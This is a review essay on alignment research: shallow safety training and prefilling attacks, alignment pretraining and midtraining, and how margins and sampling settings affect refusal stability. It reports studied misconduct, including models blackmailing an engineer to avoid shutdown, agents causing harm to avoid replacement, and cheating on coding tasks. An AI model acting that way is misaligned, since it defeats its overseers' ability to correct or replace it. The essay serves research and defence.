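RLHF with a KL penalty has no such cap, but the model still has to sample a rare reply before training can reinforce it. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO don't have this problem, because the developer supplies the reply. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) offers some support for this approach. In its experiments with Qwen2.5 base models, methods that learned only from the model's own samples did poorly on safety, and hybrids that also learned from supplied replies did better. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model finds replies that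 score well without being good, so the rarity of safe replies may explain little of the difference.

### Too few tokens, not too many

Most of the evidence for this position concerns refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that ordinary safety training changes too little of a reply. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared the predictions of safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with those of their base models at each token. The KL divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Training had made the models unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but had changed far less about how they would continue one.

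A few tokens of refusal at the start of a reply are enough to pass an ordinary safety test. The base Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The base model had learned from pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. The weakness appears when a reply already starts with harmful text. The trained Llama 2 went on to give a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens of one, and in 57.0% when given 40.

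Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely as a whole by lowering the probability of its first token alone. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stops there. First, people who write example replies don't write ones that begin to comply and then refuse. Second, in reinforcement learning, the model's own replies soon nearly all begin with a refusal, so training hardly ever reaches the middle of a harmful answer. Preference data may be a third reason, since *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the differences between preferred and rejected replies are often concentrated in the early tokens.

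*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that if the opening of a reply settles whether it is harmful, later positions contribute no training signal about harm, however long training lasts. Let h be the expected harm of a reply, given its tokens so far. The training signal at a position is the covariance between h after the next token and the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. If h is the same after every possible next token, the covariance is zero.

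Real replies can still recover after a bad start, so the signal is weak but not zero. If only one token would prevent the harm and it has probability p, the formula implies that training raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). Standard training therefore does less to encourage a recovery that is already rare. The increase is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5.

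Qi and colleagues tried to remedy this by writing the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model trained on the refusal straight after the request, and half the time after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in harmless requests with the model's original replies, to preserve its usual behaviour. The harmful answers that are cut short break off in the middle of a thought, and Qi and colleagues note that neither human writers nor a model would be likely to produce such text. The refusal itself is ordinary English, so the unlikely tokens are mostly at the point where the harmful answer stops.

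After this training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens in place, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The training also cut the rate from 54.9% to 11.3% when Qi and colleagues varied the sampling settings, but only from 36.5% to 18.4% against inputs designed to defeat the model's training. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming changed by little more than a point, and a measure of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5.

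Other methods have also changed predictions further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divided preference training into stages and found that this suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including at positions 20 to 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering. Their KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout replies to safety prompts and low on general ones, so training can change safety replies a lot without changing other replies much. However, divergence late in a reply is weak evidence of safety, because all positions share the same weights. Young shows that training on the opening can change later predictions in ways unrelated to harm.

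These results also partly support the first position, whose supporters warn about brittle behaviour such as a refusal that depends on two or three forced tokens. The disagreement is over the remedy, and the recovery examples favour more training on improbable text, at least for this weakness. However, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that trained models' internal states separated harmful from harmless replies more and more clearly as the reply went on, provided that the researchers read those states at inserted tokens of the kind that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Models may therefore already be able to recognise harm partway through a reply, and recovery examples may mostly train them to stop when they do.

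### Tokens the base model still favours

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, tried to identify the tokens on which safety training was incomplete. They call a token "base-favored" if the base model gives it a higher probability than the trained model does in the same context. On harmful requests they counted about 45 such tokens at each of the first few positions and 35 from position 15 on, compared with 30 and 25 on ordinary requests. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves.

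A base-favored token is one whose probability is lower in the trained model than in the base model. Probabilities add up to one, so any training that raises the probability of some tokens must lower that of others, and even a perfectly trained model would have base-favored tokens. The definition therefore doesn't support Bach and colleagues' reading of these tokens as signs of incomplete learning. The counts were also highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the model's predictions the most. The comparison paired the base model of Llama 3.1 with the trained version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

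The interventions are better evidence. Bach and colleagues first lowered the score of every base-favoured token at each step, in proportion to how much more the base model favoured it. In a test where replies had started badly, harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This method requires running two models at once, so they then trained the change into the weights. One part of the loss penalised high scores for the 100 most base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts. The other had the model imitate a "teacher" whose scores were 1.2 times the trained model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which moves each score a fifth further in the direction training had already taken it. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after a bad start, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

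| Trained model | Harmful answers, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 23.0% / 0.5% | 45.0 / 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 90.1% / 14.8% | 68.0 / 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 85.9% / 44.3% | 71.8 / 71.8 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 96.1% / 16.4% | 73.0 / 72.7 |

Moving further from the base model made all four models safer with almost no loss of knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance is harmful in itself. The results are weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because on Llama 2 the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues did nearly as well (0.8% against 0.5%) without targeting particular tokens, and Qwen 2.5 still gave harmful answers in almost half the cases.

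### A rule that prompting did not produce

Refusal is at least a familiar act in human text. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) studied the more exact behaviour of changing one's answer only when the person who disagrees is reliable enough. A model sees evidence that supports one of two answers with probability p. A second source then asserts the other answer and states its own probability of being right, r. The evidence adds log(p / (1 − p)) to the log-odds of the first answer and the source subtracts log(r / (1 − r)), so the model should switch exactly when r is greater than p. If r is 0.75, the model should switch when p is 0.70 but not when p is 0.80, so no fixed response to a given reliability is right every time.

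Yang and Yeung began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared several ways of getting the rule into it:

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No further training | 64% |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 72% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers | 50% |
| DPO | 85% |
| DPO, with "switch" and "keep" cases drawn from separate questions | 80% |
| IPO, a preference method with a different loss | 86% |

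The fifth and sixth rows show that the model did not need to see both decisions on the same question. The last row shows that the result does not depend on DPO's particular loss. Supervised fine-tuning on the same correct answers failed, so learning from the contrast with a wrong answer seems to have mattered. The behaviour also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy rose from 60% to an average of 87% over three runs. The trained Qwen model was still somewhat biased towards its own answer, switching only when r exceeded p by about 0.1.

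This is good evidence that some behaviour needs training, but weaker evidence that it needs unlikely tokens. The starting model had already gone through instruction training, and Yang and Yeung did not measure the base model's probabilities. The model only had to choose between two answers, and it chose correctly 64% of the time before the experiment, so probably neither answer was rare. It lacked a consistent rule for choosing between them, and training can supply one by shifting probability between replies that were already fairly likely.

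### Needing a behaviour does not make it stable

Opponents can accept that some behaviour has to come from training and still doubt that it will last. Yang and Yeung's further tests give this doubt some support. The rule carried over from decimals to percentages, with 81% accuracy, but accuracy was 43% when the source described its record as a count, such as three cases out of four. When an independent audit contradicted the source's claimed reliability, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. It had learned to read the figure in the source's own statement, and had become easier for a dishonest source to mislead.

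Even after training on the recovery examples, the improved Llama 2 was still vulnerable to later fine-tuning on harmful data. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the paper, says deeper alignment is necessary for a more robust defence but not sufficient.

Deep alignment is also harder to train when it relies on behaviour the base model found unlikely. Young proposes rewarding the model for turning back from a harmful reply at every position. The less likely the base model was to turn back, the larger the reward and the KL divergence required, and a model that must be ready to recover anywhere needs both at many positions. Young warns that the reward may become impractically large deep inside a harmful reply, and that a model can be deeply aligned on its training prompts but only shallowly aligned on new ones.

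None of this helps a developer who needs a behaviour that the base model almost never shows, since the final model won't have it if training leaves it out. But the base model's probabilities also come from training, so a developer who can change the text it learns from may be able to make the behaviour more likely from the start.

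## The case for changing the base model first

A developer who wants a model to accept shutdown calmly can train the base model on thousands of documents in which an AI does so, until the model gives calm acceptance a fair probability when it writes an AI assistant's reply. Later training then doesn't have to change the model's behaviour as much.

Suppose the added text raises a wanted behaviour's base probability from 0.001 to 0.5. Under the RLHF formula, the reward advantage needed to bring it to 99% drops from 11.5β to 4.6β. Training that learns from the model's own samples also needs about five attempts, instead of 3,000, for a 95% chance that the behaviour appears at least once.

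Changing the base model first helps Taylor's quantilizer even more. If the base model already shows the behaviour half the time, a q of 0.5 is enough to make it reliable, and no reply can become more than twice as likely as before, compared with 1,000 times for the rarer behaviour. Reliable good behaviour then mostly stops conflicting with a tight limit on bad behaviour, as long as the added text doesn't also make the harmful acts more likely.

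Another argument is that no training set includes every situation an AI system will meet, and where later training offers no example, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this explains why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. The models' safety training was almost entirely ordinary chat, but in the scenario the model acted on its own with software tools. The researchers believe the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued as AIs in such stories do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

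The idea of shaping a base model's behaviour through its training data is a few years old. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues added short tags, called control sequences, to the pretraining text to mark whether a passage is the kind people want. The model still learns from the bad passages, but as text that follows a bad tag, so the developer can later supply the good tag to elicit better text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased undesirable material to put it in a suitable context. Both methods keep the bad material and change its context instead of deleting it.

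### Training models from scratch

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the most direct test. They suspected that web text about AI, from science fiction to safety research, leads models to expect misbehaviour from an AI, so that a model playing an AI assistant behaves accordingly. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the material about AI:

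- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, a list of blocked terms removed most text about AI, which came to about 9% of the pretraining data.
- A third model learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations choose badly.
- A fourth had the same share of documents in which AIs choose well.

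Other language models wrote the documents as news articles, research papers, lectures and stories. Each document also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of matching documents for each of 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option, first as a base model and then after further training.

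| Model | Base, matched questions | Base, unmatched | Trained, matched | Trained, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, and the benefit carried over to questions without matching documents. Claude Opus 4.5 had written both sets of questions in the same format, so the benefit carried over to new topics more than to new kinds of task.

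Random guessing would score 50%, so the unfiltered base model's 45% is close to chance. This model also had the strongest bias towards one answer position, regardless of the options' content. Part of the fall to 9% may therefore come from learning to tell the options apart rather than from losing a preference for the bad one.

The questions also measure something too narrow to establish the position. Each prompt ends just before the letter of the answer, so the model only chooses between "A" and "B", and both letters are common after such a prompt. This doesn't show how likely the base model was to write an aligned reply in its own words. Tice and colleagues also didn't measure how much later training had to change any token's probability, so it is an inference that their documents reduced the change needed.

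### What survived later training

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on about 270,000 pairs. For the trained models in the table, Tice and colleagues began each conversation with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With this prompt, the model that had learned from good examples chose the bad option on 9% of the matched questions, and the unfiltered model chose it on 34%.

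The result for the model that had learned from bad examples is harder to explain. It started slightly worse than the unfiltered model but ended much better, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target that behaviour. If so, a developer who only tries to make bad behaviour unlikely in the base model may be removing exposure that would help later training.

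They also tried adding the documents late, either during midtraining alone or in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end. Both methods used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding the documents throughout. The next table gives the rates on matched questions, this time without a system prompt for the trained models. The unfiltered model scored 44.7% as a base model and 34.9% after training.

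| When the documents came | Good examples, base / trained | Bad examples, base / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% / 13.2% | 50.8% / 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% / 24.2% | 67.2% / 44.6% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.9% / 15.2% | 73.5% / 45.7% |

Documents seen late in pretraining shifted the base model most, toward both good and bad behaviour. Bad examples that appeared only late left the trained model worse than the unfiltered one, so the surprising benefit of bad examples appeared only when they were present throughout pretraining.

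All three models with good examples got worse during later training, by 4 to 18 percentage points. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in that training, which mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, and the documents, which concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. This explanation seems plausible, but it means that later training can weaken good behaviour that it neither targets nor opposes. The base model with the lowest rate, 0.9%, also didn't become the best model after later training, so a base model's score didn't reliably predict its final one. However, each condition had only one training run, and some of these differences may be chance.

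A LessWrong commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* asked whether the benefit came from the content of the documents or from their place in training, and guessed that it was mostly the content. A finished base model that was given the same kind of documents in an extra stage at the end nearly matched the model that had seen them throughout, which offers some support for this guess. Developers can therefore try a new set of documents without repeating an expensive pretraining run.

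Models can reach similarly low scores through ordinary training, without these documents. Tice and colleagues also tested the trained 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which chose the bad option 17% and 15% of the time without a system prompt. The comparison is loose because those models had different data and more extensive later training.

With the documents, average scores on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model that had good examples throughout lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests. Each condition was run only once, so it is unclear how much of these drops is ordinary variation.

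Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the benefit lasted. But the unfiltered model also kept what it had gained from later training, and no model moved back towards its base model's behaviour. The result is therefore no evidence that behaviour lasts longer when the base model already favoured it. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips made all four models broadly misaligned, and the good examples did not consistently protect against this.

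### Larger models and more realistic conduct

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a repeat of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another on the same number of tokens of their bad examples, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

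On the multiple-choice questions, the copies scored in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. In chat tests, the good and bad examples mostly helped about equally, though the bad examples helped more on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible programming tasks that test whether it cheats, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

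One hypothesis in the OpenAI study is that documents about AI misconduct make the subject more salient to the model, however the AI in them behaves. This would also fit the surprising success of the bad examples in Tice and colleagues' study. It would count against the simple version of the position, that a model will do what the AIs in its training text usually do. However, OpenAI tested only one kind of document and notes that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

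Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got better results by training base models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the company's constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a test on a small Claude model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic has used the study's methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

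Tice and colleagues had earlier tried old novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but these had little effect. Anthropic's stories described the character's reasons and state of mind, and its models were more capable, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered.

The same study contains strong evidence for ordinary fine-tuning. It trained models on 3 million tokens of chat in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful answers. This cut misconduct across three scenarios from 22% to about 1% or less, even though the AI faces the dilemma itself in those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues recommend using documents and chats together. Documents taught the facts of the constitution better than chats with the same content. But what the models reported as Claude's beliefs still differed from what they reported as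 their own, so a model can learn about a character without fully taking it on.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, found something similar with Gemini 3 Flash. Chat fine-tuning improved scores on every alignment test, and midtraining improved scores on most of them. After early versions of the midtraining, the model could list the desired traits but did not yet reliably act on them. The team spent many weeks without a positive result and often saw severe losses of ability, so the method is harder to use than the modest drawbacks reported by Tice and colleagues suggest.

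*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the more speculative worry that a capable model may recognise the added documents as fabricated and come to distrust its developers. Nothing else in the training data refers to these documents, which could give them away. The essay reports no experiment in which this happened, but there is related evidence that base models can learn which documents are reliable and treat them differently from unreliable ones.

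### Documents as a guide to later examples

The simplest account of these methods is that documents make good conduct likely before later training begins. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) shows that documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two copies of a small Llama base model were each trained on a set of documents about the model's supposed values. One set explained a taste for certain cheeses by a concern for affordability, and the other explained the same taste by pro-American values. Both copies then had identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, which fitted either explanation. Afterwards the first copy preferred affordable things in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

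Li and colleagues also tested documents about accepting replacement, followed by fine-tuning on short conversations. In scenarios where an AI agent could do harm to avoid replacement, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with written reasoning, lowered these rates to 48% and 14%. With the documents alone, misconduct stayed far higher than with both, which suggests that the documents did more than make good conduct likely before fine-tuning. On Qwen3-32B, though, fine-tuning with written reasoning matched the combined result when it had enough examples, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

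Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later examples contradict the documents. Their models assigned trading crews to jobs in an invented world, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. A 110-billion-parameter model first learned from 190 million tokens about the charter, then was fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheaper crew against the charter, that figure fell to 13%. The same change also weakened a model whose documents had favoured profit, from 92% to 46%.

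This is less strange than it looks from the token counts. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 can distinguish between them. If each of those makes the profit motive ten times more plausible relative to the charter, together they shift the odds by a factor of 10¹⁶⁴, which would overwhelm any reasonable prior. The documents could settle a question that the examples left open, but they couldn't outweigh even a few examples on the other side. Real training data contain mistakes and conflicting incentives, so a developer who prepares the base model well still has to check the training that follows.

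Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples to test whether the documents could teach them. Compliance with those clauses rose from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them, which matters for behaviour that developers can describe but not demonstrate. Most of these results come from a single artificial task with one run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have more effective methods.

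The effect also depended on the kind of later training. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning. In both cases, the training examples were consistent with either motive. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

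## The case that base probability is the wrong thing to measure

When a trained model answers a question, the base model plays no part. Software picks tokens using the trained model's probabilities, so a token that went from 0.001 in the base model to 0.99 in the trained one will appear 99 times in 100. People who hold this position consider the earlier probability no longer relevant.

Suppose two training runs start from different base models, one that often accepts shutdown calmly and one that almost never does, and happen to end with the same weights. The two trained models would have the same probabilities for every prompt and would respond in the same way to rounding or to further training on the same data. Base probability can therefore matter for reliability only through its effect on the trained weights. A developer who could measure that effect directly would no longer need base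 probability, but it is hard to know what to measure.

### Probability, margin and weight change

The usual proposal is to measure the margin instead, which is the gap in log-probability between the trained model's chosen option and its nearest rival. With only two options, a margin of m gives the chosen one a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), so a margin of 0 is an even split and a margin of 4.6 is 99 to 1. Base probability describes the same choice before training. How far training moved the model's weights is a separate matter, because a small change can reverse a decision if it affects the right weights, while a large one can leave the decision unchanged.

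Two prompts might each have two possible replies, with the base model giving the wanted reply a probability of 0.001 in both cases. Training then favours the wanted reply by a log-odds margin of 0.5 on the first prompt and 6 on the second, which raises its probability to 62% and 99.75%. If the software always picks the more likely reply, the model passes a test on both prompts.

Now suppose that something disturbs the margins, such as a rewording of the prompts. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, a decision flips whenever the disturbance falls below −m:

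```
P(flip) = Φ( −m / s )

m = 0.5, s = 1:   Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31
m = 6,   s = 1:   Φ(−6)   ≈ 0.000000001
```

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first decision flips 31% of the time and the second about once in a billion times, although the base model gave both replies the same probability.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested this formula by rounding model weights. The formula roughly predicted flip rates in reward models that output a single score, but failed for some models that judge by choosing between "A" and "B". *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) also found that flips under rounding were concentrated among decisions the model was unsure about, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found them concentrated among decisions with small margins.

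The one-in-a-billion figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Large disturbances may be more common than under a normal distribution, and a disturbance may push mainly in one direction. If further training lowered the margin of 6 by 3 and the random part stayed the same, the decision would flip 0.13% of the time, more than a million times as often.

### Sampling settings

The margin also matters when software samples a token instead of always taking the likeliest. The software divides every log-probability by a setting called temperature, written T, before converting the results back into probabilities. With two options, this divides the margin by T, which raises the odds to the power 1/T. A temperature below 1 widens the margin, and one above 1 narrows it. At 0, by convention, the software always takes the likeliest token.

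If the odds are 99 to 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises them to 9,801 to 1 (99²), and a temperature of 1.5 lowers them to about 21 to 1. The table shows how often the model samples the less likely option.

| Decision | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 42% |
| Margin of 4.6 (99 to 1) | 0.01% | 1% | 4.5% |
| Margin of 6 | 0.0006% | 0.25% | 1.8% |

A decision can be safe from small disturbances and still go wrong often enough to matter. In the earlier example, disturbances almost never flipped the decision with a margin of 6, but ordinary sampling at temperature 1 picks the other option about once in 400 tries. A service that faced the same choice a million times a day would choose wrongly about 2,500 times.

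Top-p truncation, another common setting, keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. Like temperature, it uses the trained model's probabilities, not the base model's. With p at 0.95, the less likely option in a 99-to-1 decision can never appear. If the software applies temperature first, that option is still excluded at a temperature of 1.5, where the likelier option has 95.5%, but it can appear at 2, where the likelier option has about 91%. Truncation can remove good conduct just as easily. If the trained model gives a useful warning 3% of the time and something else the other 97%, truncation at 0.95 removes the warning.

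The margin over the nearest rival can mislead when there are many rivals. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.01 equally. The margin is 11.5, which looks very safe, but at a temperature of 1.5 the thousand tokens together have a 32% chance of supplying the next word. The model still refuses if most of them begin a refusal in different words, but not if they begin harmful answers. The useful margin for safety is therefore the one between kinds of reply, counting all the possible wordings of each.

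Sampling can change whether a model refuses a harmful prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four instruction-tuned models 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds for each. On 18% to 28% of the prompts, a model refused in some runs and complied in others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones.

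Prasad and Pal (2026) ran a larger experiment in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A panel of six other models judged about 322,000 responses.

Temperature was the larger risk. Among the vulnerable models, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0, even where the average rate of successful attacks changed only modestly. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. At a temperature of 0, a model that is slightly more likely to refuse one prompt and slightly more likely to answer another will refuse the first and answer the second every time. With sampling, it sometimes answers the first or refuses the second, and the average hardly changes. Prasad and Pal therefore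 recommend that anyone making safety claims at higher temperatures report results from several samples per prompt.

Lower precision mattered less. With 4-bit weights, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The damage was clear mainly in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Low precision and high temperature together mostly did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

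The same settings disrupted some models and hardly affected others, which fits the idea that a model's own margins determine how well it withstands a disturbance. The experiment did not vary base probability, so it cannot show whether base probability matters. The vulnerable models might be the ones whose safety training relied most on unlikely tokens, or they might have had less safety training.

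### Likely characters with unlikely words

Another argument is that the base model matters but the token is the wrong unit of measurement. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, later training mostly brings out one of the many characters that the base model can simulate. A character can be likely even if any particular sentence it might say is unlikely.

Suppose a base model reads a request for a dangerous recipe and gives equal weight to two characters who might answer, one conscientious and one careless. The conscientious character would decline, but could do so in hundreds of ways, and uses one particular sentence with a probability of 0.002. The careless character uses the same sentence with a probability of 0.00002. The sentence then has a base probability of

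```
0.5 · 0.002 + 0.5 · 0.00002 ≈ 0.001
```

The base model already gave a conscientious answer half the time, and the sentence is just one wording of it. A developer who looked only at the sentence's probability of 0.001 might wrongly think the training had to force an improbable reply. Another base model could give the sentence the same probability because it almost never declines, whatever the wording.

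The example also shows why an unlikely sentence can be very informative. The conscientious character is 100 times more likely to say it, so by Bayes' rule the sentence raises that character's weight from 50% to 99%. The size of this update depends on how much more likely the sentence is from one character than from the other, not on its overall probability. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of this idea, in which fine-tuning works roughly like giving the base model evidence about who is speaking. This idea would help explain why a prompt alone got safe replies from an untuned Llama 2.

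One result cited for this view concerns models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. These models then expressed a desire to harm people, as if training had selected a malicious character. The same kind of training did not make models broadly misaligned when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same but implied something different about its author. This is weaker evidence against base probability than it seems, because the request should also make insecure code much likelier under the base model. Training should therefore change the model less whether the effect depends on base probability or on what the code implies about its author.

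Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version goes somewhat too far. Most of a trained model's features, the internal patterns of activity that represent concepts, also exist in its base model. One study they cite found that under 1% were specific to the trained model. But the new features often concern refusal and other behaviour that base models rarely show, so the percentage may understate how much safety training adds.

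They also describe a coin-toss experiment in which a user's message says the coin will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, then stops just before the result. In one version, where heads meant the preferred task, the trained model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Training had mainly targeted the assistant's replies, but it also changed how the model predicted the user's words, which nobody could have learned from the base model's probabilities.

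Looking at the character a reply expresses, rather than its exact words, still relies on base probability in a different form. A developer could sample a thousand replies to a request from the base model, count how many decline in any wording, and use that share instead of the probability of one sentence. The share of replies that calmly accept shutdown might still be tiny.

### Whether a rare start leaves a small margin

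Defenders of base probability can argue that it helps predict the margin. In a choice between two replies, the final margin is the starting log-odds plus whatever training adds. A reply with a base probability of 0.001 starts at −6.9, and one with a base probability of 0.5 starts at 0. If training adds 8 to both, they end with margins of 1.1 and 8. Under the disturbance used earlier, the first would flip about 14% of the time and the second practically never.

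More training does not necessarily remove the disadvantage of a reply that started out rare. Under the RLHF formula, the starting odds carry over in full, so a reply that began ten times rarer ends with a log-odds margin 2.3 lower for the same difference in reward. However, those are the odds after any supervised fine-tuning, which has often already made the reply common. A developer could also keep training until every important margin reached a set target, and base probability would then affect only the amount of training needed.

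*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary preference training often fails to make the preferred reply in a pair more probable than the other. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the point where the loss on held-out data was lowest, which is where a developer would normally stop. The training loss kept falling, mostly because the model widened the gap in pairs it already ordered correctly.

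Chen and colleagues proved that if the reference model favours the rejected reply by c in log-probability, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss for that pair falls to −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of about 0.69. With a β of 0.1, a preferred reply that is a thousand times less likely than its rival (c = 6.9) needs a loss of 0.41, which is easy to reach. But log-probabilities add up over a long reply, so c can be much larger and the ranking much harder to correct. At c = 50, the loss has to fall below 0.007.

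This is good evidence that the starting odds often determine the final ranking when training stops at the usual point. But those odds again come from the reference model, not the base model. The pairs also come from a fixed dataset, so a model may rank two replies wrongly without ever writing either of them.

### What the margin leaves out

If the margin captured everything that matters, decisions with large margins should also survive further training best. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one goal, then on another, and measured how strongly the model favoured the first goal's preferred replies before and after the second stage.

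When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on one dataset, the largest margins on helpfulness pairs shrank the most. On another dataset, where the goals were instruction-following and honesty, the largest margins grew the most. A large margin can shrink more than others and still leave the pair in the right order, so the first result doesn't mean that confident decisions flipped more often. Together, the results mean that the size of a margin before further training is a poor guide to whether that training will increase or reduce it.

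The size of the weight change was no better a guide to how much the model's preferences would change. On two datasets that paired helpfulness with harmlessness, the second stage of training changed the trained weights by about 9%. The model's average preference for helpful replies, measured relative to the starting model, fell by 69% on one dataset, while its preference for harmless replies rose by 20% on the other. The preference for harmless replies had been far stronger to begin with, which fits the idea that strong preferences last, but the training signals also differed.

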